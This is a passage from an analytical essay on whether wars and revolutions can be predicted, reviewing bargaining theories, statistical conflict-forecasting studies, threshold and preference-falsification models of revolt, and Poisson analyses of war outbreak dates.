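The argument about endings is serious, and Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) agreed that existing theories of the commitment problem failed to answer it. In their model, the destruction caused by war gradually reduces what either side could gain by fighting on, until a promise of peace becomes believable. If so, the two sides can't sign the final settlement on the first day because they can't trust it until they have fought.

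Powell's figures on the length of wars support Gartzke's argument for wars between states but weaken it for civil wars. The 78 wars between states from 1816 to 1985 lasted about 15 months on average, and only 13 lasted three years or more. If commitment problems produce long fights to the finish, they caused few of these wars. But of the 123 civil wars that started between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten. It is hard to believe that the two sides were still learning about each other's resolve after a decade of fighting. Gartzke thought that commitment problems were more prominent in civil wars. Length is an imperfect guide to a war's cause, because a war over a power shift can be short if one side wins quickly, as in the two-year example.

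Powell also argues that hidden information is a strange explanation for the start of the Second World War. It would mean that Britain fought because it didn't know how much Hitler wanted and offered too little. Britain was unsure about Hitler for most of the 1930s, but as it learned more, it became more convinced that he wanted things it would never concede, and war became more likely. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he could see no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east.

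This is an important case for forecasting, because forecasters with better information about Hitler's aims would have predicted war more confidently. But the case is not clear-cut, since Hitler may have been unsure whether Britain would fight for Poland after giving way over Czechoslovakia. Powell accepts that the events of 1939 can be read this way, but thinks this uncertainty doesn't explain Germany's all-out offensive the following summer.

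### A visible danger can be avoided

Another difficulty in forecasting wars from shifts in power is that if outsiders can see a dangerous shift coming, so can the two governments, and they can do something about it.

Fearon notes that a rising state may want to give away some of its new strength to avoid being attacked. In the two-year example, B has to leave A with at least a 40% chance of winning next year. He suggests that the old European custom of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory let its rivals gain some too, may have served this purpose.

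The rising state may also decide not to build up its power. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, a blog post from Political Violence at a Glance, introduces work by Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, who argue that most power shifts large and fast enough to cause a war come from a decision to build weapons, especially nuclear ones. Suppose that B's growing strength in the example comes from a weapons programme that A would notice at once. If B started the programme, A would attack and B would end up with 30. B could expect at least that much from a settlement without the programme, so it doesn't start it, and there is neither a shift in power nor a war. On this argument, war is likely when A can't tell whether B is arming. Debs and Monteiro apply it to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which was partly meant to stop weapons programmes that Iraq turned out not to have.

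Economic growth is harder to stop, and anyone can follow it in published statistics, but it is usually slow. When war would destroy 10% of the prize, Powell's rule requires the chance of winning to shift by more than 11 percentage points between one round of bargaining and the next, and few economies outgrow a neighbour's fast enough to cause such a shift.

Sensible governments can therefore go to war because of a commitment problem even when nothing is hidden. But a forecaster can make full use of this only when a shift in power is large, sudden, visible and impossible to stop, and such shifts are much rarer than rising powers. Slow shifts usually leave room for a deal, and a state that chooses to arm quickly has good reason to do it in secret.

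### Leaders who misjudge in the same direction

Consistent misjudgement by leaders would also make war easier for outsiders to predict, but it is hard to establish.

Fearon lists many wars that scholars have blamed on one side's failure to see that the other would fight. Japan misjudged the United States in 1941, North Korea misjudged it in 1950, and the United States then misjudged China. Such a list doesn't establish that leaders tend to be too optimistic, because leaders who overestimate a rival's resolve make concessions and stay at peace, so they never appear on it.

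The hidden-cost model shows how studying only wars can mislead. When B's cost of war was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 40, A made its best demand and B fought if its cost was below 10. A correctly believed that B's cost averaged 20, but in the crises that led to war it averaged only 5. A historian who studied only those wars would find that A had overestimated B's cost every time, and might conclude that A was overconfident even though it had judged the odds correctly. To find a real bias, researchers would have to include crises that ended peacefully and look at what leaders believed beforehand.

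Fearon's account of the 1904 war between Russia and Japan gives useful evidence of what each side believed about its chances. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win. The Japanese chief of staff put his own side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. The two estimates add up to well over 100%, so at least one of them was wrong. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how far its own army had improved. It couldn't prove this to the Russians without giving away its plans.

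Most European observers agreed with the Russians, so an outsider relying on expert opinion would have made the same mistake. The main exception was Britain, which had recently become Japan's ally and knew more about Japanese forces. Russia's error was therefore visible in advance, but only to a government with special access.

In July 1914, Germany had plenty of warnings and discounted them. The German secretary of state wrote that there was certain to be "some blustering" in St Petersburg. Three days later, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia wouldn't tolerate military measures against Serbia. When the ambassador in London reported that Britain might join in, the chancellor worried that Britain and France would back Russia because they thought Germany was bluffing. Fearon doesn't treat any of this as stupidity, since Russia would have had good reason to make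 threats whether or not it meant them, and so the Germans couldn't learn much from hearing one. A forecaster reading the same telegrams would have had similar difficulty judging whether Russia would fight.

Leaders may well be biased, and these cases don't rule it out, but they don't show a bias that outsiders could have measured in time to predict a war.

### Predicting disputes between states

Gartzke's boldest claim is that nobody can tell which crises will become wars. To test it, researchers have to start with states that are already in a dispute and try to predict which of them will go to war. Predicting which pairs of states will get into a dispute doesn't test the claim. Such predictions may be very accurate just because neighbours quarrel more than distant countries, which Gartzke never denied.

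Beck, King and Zeng (2000), in *Improving Quantitative Studies of International Conflict*, predicted new militarised disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. They used 23,529 cases, each a pair of states in one year between 1947 and 1989, and kept only pairs that were roughly neighbours or included a major power. A new dispute occurred in 976 cases (4.1%). Most disputes of this kind never become wars.

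Earlier researchers may have got weak results because they assumed that the causes of war work the same way everywhere. Swaziland and St Lucia aren't going to fight, and making one of them slightly more democratic won't change that. In a pair like Iran and Iraq, a slightly more democratic government might make a big difference. If researchers average thousands of pairs like Swaziland and St Lucia with a few like Iran and Iraq, they will find almost no effect.

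The usual statistical model, a logit, multiplies each cause by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability along a single S-shaped curve. Beck and his co-authors used a neural network that combines several such curves, so the effect of one cause, such as democracy, can depend on all the others, such as whether the two states share a border or have fought recently. Flexible models can easily fit chance patterns in the data, so the researchers tested theirs on years they had kept out of the training data.

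The model gave 16.9% of disputes a probability above one half, while the logit gave none that high. This was striking at the time because, according to Beck and colleagues, no legitimate statistical model using yearly data had ever correctly forecast an international conflict with a probability above one half.

Scott de Marchi, Christopher Gelpi and Jeffrey Grynaviski challenged Beck, King and Zeng's case for neural networks in *Untangling Neural Nets* (2004). They concluded that neural networks do not perform substantially better than a logit or an even simpler method. FORRT's *Improving Quantitative Studies of International Conflict*, an entry in a catalogue of attempts to repeat published studies, lists their study as a failed replication. Beck, King and Zeng replied in *Theory and Evidence in International Conflict* that their critics had built into their logit an assumption about the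 effect of democracy, which was one of the points in dispute. They also said that the network improved on the logit by as much as the logit improved on a model with no theoretical variables. How large an improvement that is depends on how much the theoretical variables had added.

Counting the disputes to which a model gave a probability above one half is a poor way to compare models. Suppose two models pick out the same 30 cases as the most dangerous, and 15 of them turn into disputes. One model gives each case a 45% chance and the other gives each a 55% chance. By this count, the first model predicted none of the disputes and the second predicted all 15, yet they rank the cases identically and have the same Brier score on these 30 cases. A jump from 0 to 16.9% can come from a real improvement or from a fairly small change in the probabilities, and the count alone can't show which.

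In *Forecasting is Difficult, Especially about the Future* (2013), Gleditsch and Michael Ward tried adding information to their forecasts about what states were arguing over and how they were handling the argument. Gleditsch reports that this could improve forecasts of conflict between states, but that a lack of data limited its use. It makes sense that it would help, since a government can make a new claim or walk out of talks in a day. But they too were forecasting disputes, and their work doesn't test whether anyone can tell which disputes will become wars.

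Cranmer and Desmarais (2016), in *What can we Learn from Predictive Modeling?*, went further and tested whether the standard causes help forecast conflict at all. They forecast which states would start a conflict with which others in each year from 1979 to 2001, using only information from earlier years. Some of their models used only the record of past conflicts, including who had fought whom and whether two states had fought the same opponents. Others used the standard causes, such as trade, alliances, the balance of power and democracy, and some used both.

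The best model tested used only the past five years of conflicts. Adding the standard causes usually made the forecasts worse. A procedure for removing unhelpful variables regularly removed alliances, trade, the power ratio and joint democracy, although sharing a border remained useful. The neural network generally did worse than a version of the ordinary logit, but the margins of error overlapped.

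Cranmer and Desmarais scored the models with a measure suited to rare events, which averages the share of a model's warnings that are correct over stricter and looser standards for issuing a warning. The best model scored slightly over 7%, while random guessing would have scored well under 1%. They describe this as correctly predicting about 7% of conflicts, but it is closer to meaning that about 7 in every 100 warnings were right, or roughly 13 false alarms for each correct one. On the more familiar AUC, the scores were around 0.9, and the models with only standard causes did better than those with only past conflicts, so the poor performance of the standard causes depends partly on the measure used.

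The result is also weaker evidence against the commitment problem than it may seem, because Cranmer and Desmarais included the current ratio of power between two states, but Fearon's and Powell's theory is about how fast that ratio will change. In the two-year example, A's 80% chance of winning this year would be no reason for war if it were still 80% next year.

### Predicting which disputes become wars

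Research on arms races comes closer to testing Gartzke's claim. Michael Wallace (1979) examined 99 serious disputes involving major powers between 1816 and 1965. An arms race preceded 28 of them, and 23 of those ended in war. Only three of the other 71 did. If those figures were right, one visible fact would separate disputes with an 82% chance of war from disputes with a 4% chance, and the outcome would be largely predictable.

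Wallace's results linking arms races to war haven't held up well. Critics objected that he had counted each of the two world wars once for every pair of states that fought. Since the great powers were all arming before those wars, two events appeared in his data as many cases of an arms race leading to war. Paul Diehl (1983) counted again, with a different measure of military build-ups. He found that only a quarter of the disputes that followed a build-up on both sides became wars, and that ten of the 13 wars in his data had no such build-up beforehand.

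Paul Senese and John Vasquez made the fullest attempt to identify such causes in *The Steps to War* (2008). For militarised disputes from 1816 to 2001, they examined whether the two states went to war over the dispute or in the following five years. They proposed that states approach war in steps. The states quarrel over territory, then look for allies, build up their forces and clash repeatedly until they become established rivals. Each step makes the other side more hostile and the next step more likely.

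Research has found that disputes over territory were more likely to lead to war than disputes over policy or over who should govern a country. Outside allies, repeated disputes and an arms race raised the risk further. This pattern was clearest before 1945. During the Cold War, alliances no longer increased the danger in the same way, so a forecaster relying on the earlier pattern would have misjudged their effect.

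This evidence about which disputes become wars counts against the original version of Gartzke's argument, in which all states that meet the conditions for war face about the same risk. It fits the corrected version more easily, because that version allows the risk to differ between crises. But Senese and Vasquez estimated the risks from the same disputes they were trying to explain, so their results show that some disputes are more dangerous than others but not how many of the dangerous ones a forecaster could have identified beforehand.

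The importance of territory is also evidence about which theory is right. In the hidden-cost model, the value of the prize does not affect the chance of war. If the prize were worth 200 instead of 100 and the costs stayed the same, A would demand more, B would be willing to give up more, and the risk would still be 1/2 − a/(2C), where a is A's cost of war and C is the highest cost that B might have. The model therefore implies that caring more about land than about tariffs would not by itself make a state more likely to fight over land. The commitment problem offers a reason why land is different, since a state that gives up a ridge or a river crossing may be weaker in the next quarrel. Land may also be harder to bargain over because governments struggle to guess how much a rival cares about it, in which case hidden information still contributes to the risk of war.

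The steps to war are more useful for identifying dangerous disputes than for predicting when they will lead to war. Two states can remain rivals over the same border for decades, and a warning of war within five years may be correct even if there is no war in the first four.

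## Hidden discontent, thresholds and triggers in revolts and civil wars

In a dispute between two states, each government usually has some idea of how far it will go. A revolt depends on what thousands of people would do if they saw others taking to the streets, and nobody knows this, not even the people who would lead the revolt. This matters for forecasting war because some revolts, such as Syria's in 2011, turn into civil wars.

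### People who hide what they think

The French Revolution of 1789, the Russian Revolution of February 1917 and the Iranian Revolution of 1979 surprised almost everyone involved. *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), by the economist Timur Kuran, collects the evidence. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah left Iran, the CIA judged his position very secure. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, the exiled cleric who led the revolution, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive the protests. Early in 1917 Lenin told an audience in Switzerland that older men like himself wouldn't live to see Russia's great upheaval, which began within weeks.

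Kuran's explanation is *preference falsification*, which means publicly expressing political views that differ from one's private ones. In his model, people who publicly take a side gain benefits such as company and social support, and they gain more when the side has more supporters. They also dislike pretending to support a side, especially one far from what they want. They ignore their own effect on who governs when they choose a side, because one person's opinion almost never decides it. Someone who hates the government will therefore praise it while nearly everyone else does, and change sides once enough others have. The people who hate it most switch first, which encourages people with milder objections to follow.

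Kuran works through several versions of an imaginary country. In all four rows below, nobody opposes the government in public.

| Change in the country | Support people must expect the opposition to have before a revolution starts | Support the opposition ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| None | No amount is enough | None |
| Private discontent rises | More than 50% | 80% |
| The opposition also gets better at rewarding its supporters | More than 20% | 100% |
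| Private discontent rises again | More than 15% | 100% |

In the last row, a fifth of the population privately agrees with the opposition completely, but each of them stays quiet because all the others do. An observer relying on what people said would see the same unanimous support in every row.

Kuran thinks the governments of France and Iran helped to start the revolutions there by easing repression. The Shah gave the press more freedom and allowed civilians in military courts to have open trials, apparently to get ahead of President Carter's human rights campaign. In Russia, the regiments that normally protected the Tsar were at the front, and most of their replacements were new recruits. On 23 February 1917, food queues, 20,000 locked-out workers, off-duty soldiers and a Women's Day march happened to be on the streets of Petrograd at the same time. The Tsarina wrote that the protesters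 would probably stay at home if it were very cold. An observer could have known about the Shah's reforms or the inexperienced garrison in advance, but governments often ease repression without losing power.

Kuran deliberately chose revolutions that people had not anticipated, so his cases can't show how often revolutions come as a surprise. It is also too easy to infer hidden discontent from the fact that people revolted. As Kuran points out, people exaggerate afterwards how early they turned against the old government. Private opinions recorded beforehand would be better evidence.

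In the years before 1989, polls in East Germany recorded a steep fall in young people's attachment to the state, but few East Germans knew of it. *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* (Lohmann, 1994) describes these polls, which the Central Institute for Youth Research in Leipzig conducted anonymously and in writing, usually with more than 1,000 people at a time. In Czechoslovakia, the official bulletin on public opinion carried a reminder that it was "not meant for the public, which means not even for your friends", as Kuran notes in *Now out of Never* (1991), his study of the revolutions of 1989. He argues that East Europeans who hid their dislike of communist rule misled everyone, including themselves, about the chances of a successful uprising.

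### A hundred people in a square

A revolt can be hard to predict even if nobody hides anything. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter defined a person's *threshold* as the number or share of other people who must act before that person will. He imagined 100 people in a square, one at each threshold from 0 to 99. The person at 0 breaks a window, the person at 1 then joins in, the person at 2 joins those two, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

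If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the person at 0 still breaks a window, but everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters, so no one joins in. This change raises the average threshold from 49.5 to 49.51.

In general, r(t + 1) = F(r(t)), where r(t) is the share of the crowd rioting at time t and F(r) is the share whose thresholds are no higher than r. The riot stops growing when F(r) = r. In the first crowd, each new rioter brings in one more until everyone is rioting, while in the second, the riot stops growing at 1% of the crowd.

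A crowd's average enthusiasm is therefore a poor guide to what it will do. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models Revised*, compare Granovetter's first crowd with one that is much keener to act but does nothing because nobody is willing to throw the first rock.

Granovetter found a similar jump when thresholds followed a bell curve, which may seem less contrived than the unbroken chain of thresholds in the example. He kept the average threshold at 25 and varied only the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the thresholds are. As the standard deviation increased, the number of rioters rose gradually to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of about 12.2.

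### How much better surveys would help

Preference falsification leaves forecasters short of data, some of which a survey that people trusted could supply. The jump in Granovetter's threshold model is a harder problem because forecasters could miss it even if everyone answered a survey truthfully.

Suppose 1,000 people honestly report their thresholds for joining a riot, and the standard deviation is 12.2, with the usual margin of error of about 0.5 either way. About four people in a crowd of 100 will riot if the true figure is 12, but nearly all of them will if it is 12.5. Researchers would need almost 29,000 honest answers to reduce the margin to 0.1, even if they already knew the average exactly and nobody's threshold changed before the day of the riot.

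A survey is much more useful when a population isn't so close to the tipping point. When the standard deviation of thresholds is 8, the crowd stays quiet, and when it is 16, almost everyone riots. A thousand honest answers would easily distinguish these cases, so surveys could identify many places where a mass revolt is very unlikely and some where a small trigger could start one.

Even a forecaster who knew the threshold of every resident of a city might not be able to predict what one crowd will do, because that depends on who happens to gather. Suppose that thresholds in a city range evenly from 0% to 99%, and that each crowd is a random 100 of its residents. Granovetter calculated a 37% chance that the crowd contains nobody willing to start a riot. There is another 14% chance that it contains one such person but nobody who would follow a single rioter. So 51% of crowds produce one rioter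 or none, while others produce far more.

Everyone in the crowd acts for a reason, and a forecaster who knew exactly who was in the square could predict the result. The survey doesn't provide that information, so the result is effectively random to a forecaster who has nothing else.

Granovetter's team also ran simulations in which people paid more attention to their friends than to strangers. In most versions, the crowd that would otherwise have produced 100 rioters usually produced just one. The crowd in which nobody had a threshold of 1 rarely had more than five or ten rioters. In these examples, changes to the crowd easily prevented a large riot but rarely caused one, so a forecaster who always predicted quiet would usually have been right.

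### Leipzig, Monday by Monday

The East German government crushed a revolt of 500,000 people in June 1953. Mass demonstrations did not return until 25 September 1989, when several thousand people marched in Leipzig. People marched again on each of the next twelve Mondays. Schneider (1990), in *The Triumph of Nonviolence in Leipzig*, recalls that 70,000 turned out on 9 October, although the authorities expected violence and had massed security forces. More than 300,000 marched on 6 November, and the Berlin Wall fell three days later.

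Lohmann treats the marches as public signals. East Germans learned from the turnout how many others thought badly of the government, and once they all knew this, the government could not last. A march had the most effect when more people came than expected. The presence of moderates also mattered, because the public would have learned little from a march by known dissidents.

If Lohmann is right, a revolt becomes easier to forecast once it has begun, since anyone could watch the Leipzig crowds grow from week to week. But growing crowds did not guarantee success, because on 9 October the local authorities could have ordered an attack, as the Chinese government had in Beijing that June.

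Knowing people's grievances might not have been enough to predict the first march either. In a model from Lohmann's *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* (1997), ten people each decide whether to join a revolt, which succeeds if at least three take part. Success is worth 1 to each of the ten. Each person's cost of joining is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and only that person knows it. People join if their cost is lower than the chance that their joining will decide the outcome. That chance depends on how likely the others are to join, and three different likelihoods of joining would each make everyone's expectations correct.

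| Chance that each person joins | Chance that the revolt succeeds |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 3.6% | About 0.5% |
| 28.2% | About 57% |

The costs and benefits are the same in every row, and only people's expectations of each other differ, so a survey of grievances could not distinguish the rows. Bueno de Mesquita (2010), in *Regime Change and Revolutionary Entrepreneurs*, found a similar problem in a model of militants who use violence to convince the public that hatred of the government is widespread. In that model, a revolution is possible under one set of expectations but not under another.

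Researchers could ask people what they expect others to do, but they would have to ask before a revolt starts. The sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp and two colleagues surveyed 1,300 people in Leipzig in late 1990, and many said their own actions had been politically influential. Lohmann objected that the respondents already knew the protests had succeeded. Opp replied that surveys reveal much more about the protesters' attitudes than a formal model with unrealistic assumptions does. Even if he is right, answers from 1990 can't show what a forecaster would have learned by asking in August 1989.

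### The 1995 debate on prediction

Hardly any Western scholars, officials or politicians foresaw the Soviet collapse, according to Berfrois' *The Greatest of Surprises*, an extract from the magazine *Foreign Policy*. In 1995 the *American Journal of Sociology* published a symposium on whether social scientists can predict such events. In his contribution, *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises*, Kuran argued that revolutions will keep surprising people because so much of what decides them is hidden.

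Randall Collins answered that in 1980 he had correctly predicted the Soviet empire's decline and eventual break-up. He based the prediction on its geography and resources. It faced rivals on several sides whose combined wealth exceeded its own, and he argued that an empire that takes on more than its resources can support will eventually strain its government until the government breaks down. Outsiders could observe all of this without knowing what any Soviet citizen privately thought.

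Collins accepted that his theory worked on a scale of decades, so his success is compatible with Kuran's claim that the date of a revolt is hidden. One correct forecast over such a long period is also weak evidence for the theory behind it, because a state with a steady 2% chance of collapse each year has a 55% chance of collapsing within forty years. The Soviet dissident Andrei Amalrik tried to be more precise, and asked in the title of a 1969 essay whether the Soviet Union would survive until 1984. He expected a war with China to destroy it, but no such war happened and the Soviet Union lasted until 1991.

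A government's strength can also be hard to judge from outside. In a 1989 article, Kuran repeats the economist Gordon Tullock's observation that terribly inefficient regimes, such as Albania's and North Korea's, tend to survive indefinitely if their rulers stay united. Albania's communists lost power within three years, while North Korea's rulers have stayed in power for decades since. Unity among rulers may well be what matters, but divided rulers have good reason to appear united, so outsiders may not see the division.

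Charles Tilly thought sociologists were wrong to look for one general model of revolution. In his view, the same causal mechanisms recur in many revolutions but combine differently each time. He wrote that revolutions are more like traffic jams than eclipses of the sun. The comparison suggests that forecasters might identify where a revolution is likely without being able to predict what will set it off, just as someone who knows a city can predict which roads will be blocked at rush hour but not which driver will brake too hard, or when.

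Gleditsch complains that this debate produced very little forecasting. Kuran and Lohmann built models that can reproduce past revolutions, but explaining a revolution afterwards doesn't prove that anyone could have predicted it. The same complaint applies to their pessimism, because showing that a revolt could be unpredictable is not the same as trying to predict many revolts and failing.

### Sandpiles and the size of wars

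Some scholars have compared war to a pile of sand. As grains are added one at a time, the pile gets steeper until the next grain might move a few others or bring down a whole side. Small slides are common and large ones are rare, in a regular proportion called a power law. Lewis Fry Richardson, a pioneer in the statistics of war, had found a similar pattern in wars, whose number fell by a factor of slightly less than three for each tenfold increase in deaths.

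In 2003 Lars-Erik Cederman built a computer model to explain this pattern. States on a grid collect resources from their provinces, station forces against their neighbours and attack when they have a local advantage. As technology improves, they can control more distant provinces, which upsets the balance between states. States also look for chances to attack more often when there is fighting nearby, so one war can lead to others. The sizes of the wars in the model followed a power law, but they no longer did when Cederman left out either technological change or the effect of nearby fighting.

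The model could explain why a small incident sometimes leads to an enormous war. If it is right, a forecaster can infer little from how a war started about how many people it will kill. But the model is weak evidence about timing. If a war broke out on 1 January every tenth year and the deaths followed Richardson's pattern exactly, forecasters would know the date of the next war even though they couldn't predict how deadly it would be.

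### Would another spark have done as well?

On 17 December 2010, Mohamed Bouazizi, a Tunisian vegetable seller, set himself on fire after a humiliating encounter with the police. Protests spread, and the president fled four weeks later. In the Syrian city of Dara'a, security forces arrested and tortured a group of boys who had painted graffiti on school walls. Large protests began there in March 2011, and by the end of the year Syria was in a civil war. In *The Politics of Revolutionary Surprise* (Project Syndicate), Kuran wrote that such uprisings are possible wherever repression stops people from expressing their political views openly.

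Similar incidents had not set off revolts. Another Tunisian street vendor, Abdesslem Trimech, set himself on fire in Monastir in March 2010, and there was no national uprising. In Syria, activists called for a "day of rage" in early February 2011 and hardly anyone came. As with crises between states, researchers also need to count the incidents that did not escalate.

Granovetter suggests treating each incident as a separate trial with some chance of setting off a large riot. He uses this idea to explain a finding about American cities in the 1960s, where the size of the black population was the best predictor of riots and local conditions hardly mattered. Larger communities may have had more incidents. If each incident has a 10% chance of leading to a large riot, a city with one incident has a 90% chance of avoiding a large riot, while a city with ten incidents has a 35% chance.

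The same arithmetic helps to show how much a particular trigger matters. Suppose that a country has two serious incidents a month.

| Chance that an incident starts a revolt | Average wait for a revolt | Chance of a revolt within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 months | 92% |
| 1% | About 4 years | 21% |
| 0.1% | About 42 years | 2% |

In the top row, preventing one incident would probably delay the revolt by only a few months, and a forecaster could be fairly confident of a revolt within the year without knowing what would set it off. In the bottom row, it might be decades before another spark started a revolt, and by then the country could have a different government. The trigger affects the month of the revolt in every row, but it affects whether a revolt happens at all only if the wait for a successful spark is long compared with how long the discontent lasts. Nobody has a good estimate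 of the chance that a given spark would start a revolt in Tunisia in 2010. Trimech's death suggests that it was well below 100%, but one failure isn't enough to tell 10% from 0.1%.

Friedrich Engels took an extreme view of a similar question, claiming that if Napoleon had not existed, another would have been found. Kuran replied that nobody understands what produces great leaders well enough to guarantee that one will appear when circumstances require it, and that a potential leader might join the government instead. Triggering incidents are probably easier to replace than leaders, because police humiliate people far more often than leaders like Napoleon appear.

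The table also uses the same chance for every incident. The real chance probably rose across the Arab world in January 2011, because people elsewhere had just seen Tunisians bring down a president. A forecaster who noticed this could reasonably have raised their estimate for a revolt in Egypt or Syria, but it would have come too late to foresee Tunisia's.

Even a trigger that sets off an uprising doesn't determine whether or when a civil war will follow. Tunisia's uprising never became a civil war. In Syria, army deserters announced the formation of the Free Syrian Army at the end of July 2011, more than four months after the first large protests in Dara'a. In the meantime, much depended on how many soldiers would refuse to fire on crowds and whether the deserters could get weapons. Outsiders could follow some of this in the news, so models based on news reports might give some warning of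 a new civil war even when they can't predict the protests that lead to it.

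## Whether the dates of wars look random

If the start of a war depends on hidden resolve, or on which of many incidents happens to set it off, the dates of many wars should be scattered like the dates of accidents. Researchers have been checking this since the 1940s, and they can do so without knowing what caused any of the wars. The number of wars that start around the world each year looks random. The pattern is less random over longer periods, and researchers can infer little from it about any particular pair of states.

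### Richardson's 432 years

The usual model for scattered dates is the Poisson process. Mansfield (1988), in *The Distribution of Wars over Time*, sets out what this means for wars. The chance of an outbreak in a short period must be proportional to the length of the period and must not depend on when the period begins. Two wars can't start at the same instant, and no war can make another more or less likely. If wars arrive like this at an average of λ a year, the share of years with exactly x outbreaks is

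e^(−λ) × λ^x / x!

Richardson (1944), in *The Distribution of Wars in Time*, tested the formula on a list of wars by the political scientist Quincy Wright. The list has 299 outbreaks in the 432 years from 1500 to 1931, so λ is 299/432, or about 0.69 a year. By the formula, the share of years without an outbreak should be e^(−0.69), or almost exactly half.

| Outbreaks in the year | Years on Wright's list | Years expected from the formula |
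|---|---|---|
| 0 | 223 | 216.2 |
| 1 | 142 | 149.7 |
| 2 | 48 | 51.8 |
| 3 | 15 | 12.0 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.1 |
| More than 4 | 0 | 0.3 |

Data from a true Poisson process would match the Poisson formula worse than these war dates do about three times in ten. Factory accidents, deaths from horse kicks and the particles given off by radioactive material fit the same formula. Richardson suggested that each year has the same large number of occasions for war, each with the same small chance of leading to one. A hundred occasions a year with a 0.69% chance each would fit the data, and he thought that even twenty occasions might be enough.

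Richardson got a similar result from his own list of 63 conflicts from 1820 to 1929, each of which killed between about 3,000 and 30,000 people. The two lists disagreed about many wars, but both fitted the formula, as did the dates on which the conflicts ended. He concluded that the world has a constant background of "restless desire for change" rather than of aggression, though a table of counts is limited evidence for that claim.

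Some of Richardson's results depend on how he counted. Wright had listed four of the largest wars both as wholes and in parts, and Richardson used the parts, so the First World War appears as five wars. The only years with four outbreaks are 1600, 1618, 1863 and 1914. The Thirty Years War began in 1618 and the First World War in 1914. The rate of outbreaks also varies within a year, since wars in the northern temperate zone have usually begun in spring or summer.

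### What happens over longer periods

Richardson also divided the same 432 years into longer periods and counted the outbreaks of war in each, but people who cite his yearly table often leave out this part of his paper. In a Poisson process, the variance of the counts equals their average, so the ratio of the two should be close to 1 however long the periods are.

| Length of each period | Number of periods | Variance divided by average | Chance of a ratio this high in a Poisson process |
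|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 432 | 1.09 | 9% |
| 3 years | 144 | 1.06 | 28% |
| 9 years | 48 | 1.54 | 1% |
| 27 years | 16 | 2.25 | Under 0.5% |
| 54 years | 8 | 3.56 | Under 0.1% |
| 108 years | 4 | 3.29 | 2% |
| 216 years | 2 | 0.57 | 45% |

Richardson accepted the Poisson formula for periods of 1 and 3 years, rejected it for 9, 27 and 54 years, and thought it unlikely for 108. The two halves of the record had 143 and 156 outbreaks. These counts gave no sign of a steady drift towards more or fewer wars, but two numbers are too few to test the formula.

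The rate of war therefore seems to change over generations. Only 16 wars broke out between 1716 and 1769, compared with 54 between 1824 and 1877. Someone who knew the rate for each period would have put the chance of at least one outbreak in a given year at 26% in the first period and 63% in the second.

The rate could more than triple without spoiling the yearly table's fit to the Poisson law. Richardson compared the effect to mincing meat, which makes the fat and the lean hard to tell apart. If each of the eight 54-year periods had its own constant rate, equal to its rate on Wright's list, the expected numbers of years with zero to four outbreaks would be 220.7, 143.6, 51.5, 13.1 and 2.6. These are within a few years of the figures for a single constant rate, and slightly closer to the real ones. The yearly table is therefore almost useless for deciding whether the rate was constant. Richardson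 warned that when data pass his test, "all that we can say is that so far there is no objection" to the Poisson law.

Despite that warning, *Predictions of War Duration* (2025) repeats the yearly table without the longer periods. It also fits a related curve to how long wars lasted, and concludes that attempts to predict the length of wars will fail because random events can't be predicted. But on that curve, a war's chance of ending soon rises with its age, roughly doubling between the first anniversary and the fifth, so if the curve is right, knowing a war's age would improve a forecast of when it will end.

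### The order of the years

Richardson's yearly table also ignores the order of the years. Suppose all 223 years without an outbreak had come first, followed by the 142 years with one, then the 48 with two, and so on. The table would be the same, but by the second century any forecaster would have noticed that each year without an outbreak was followed by another.

Houweling and Kuné (1984), in *Do Outbreaks of War Follow a Poisson-Process?*, made this objection and tested the dates themselves. In a Poisson process, the dates should be spread over the whole period as if each had been picked at random. They found that the outbreaks in Singer and Small's list of wars were not spread this way, even though the yearly counts fitted the Poisson formula closely.

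Mansfield points out that when Houweling and Kuné left out civil wars and tested only international ones, they could no longer reject a Poisson process. The departure from randomness in the full list may have come from the civil wars, or from combining two kinds of war whose rates changed differently. The shorter list would also have made any departure harder to detect.

Mansfield compared several lists of wars and found that they agreed poorly about which years had many outbreaks. Scholars also disagree about what counts as one war. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita's list records the fighting in Germany in 1866 as eight pairs of states, which Mansfield merged into a single war. Singer and Small count the Russian Revolution twice, as a civil war and as a war outside the system of states.

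Despite these differences, Mansfield found little in any of the lists that would help a forecaster who had only the yearly totals. After allowing for a long-term trend, a year with unusually many wars was not reliably followed by another. The trends were mostly small. The predicted number of wars a year changed by about 70% over the period covered by Wright's full list, but by 20% or less over the period covered by each of the others.

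*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) gives the best modern evidence for a constant rate. Clauset looked at the gaps between outbreaks instead of the number per year. If the chance of a new war starting somewhere in the world is constant over time, short gaps should be the most common, and each extra year of length should make a gap rarer by the same proportion. The Correlates of War data have 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, with an average gap of 1.91 years and a longest gap of 18. Clauset found that data generated at a constant rate would fit the model at least this badly about 13% of the time, so he could not reject a constant rate.

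Failing to reject a constant rate doesn't show that the rate was constant, especially with only 95 wars. At Clauset's average rate, about 26 wars would start in fifty years, but chance alone would often make the number five higher or lower. If the rate then fell by a quarter for the next fifty years, we would expect about 20 wars, and nobody could confidently distinguish that decline from chance.

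Clauset ran into this problem when he examined the "long peace" after 1945. He defined a large war as one with at least 26,625 battle deaths. Ten such wars began between 1914 and 1939, or one every 2.7 years, and only five between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years. To see whether luck could explain the calm, he kept the real dates of all 95 wars and repeatedly reassigned their death tolls at random. In 62% of the simulations, a stretch at least as long had as few large wars. He estimated that the calm would have to last about another hundred years to be convincing evidence of a real change. Because the simulations kept the real dates, they tested whether wars had become smaller and could not have detected a change in how often wars start.

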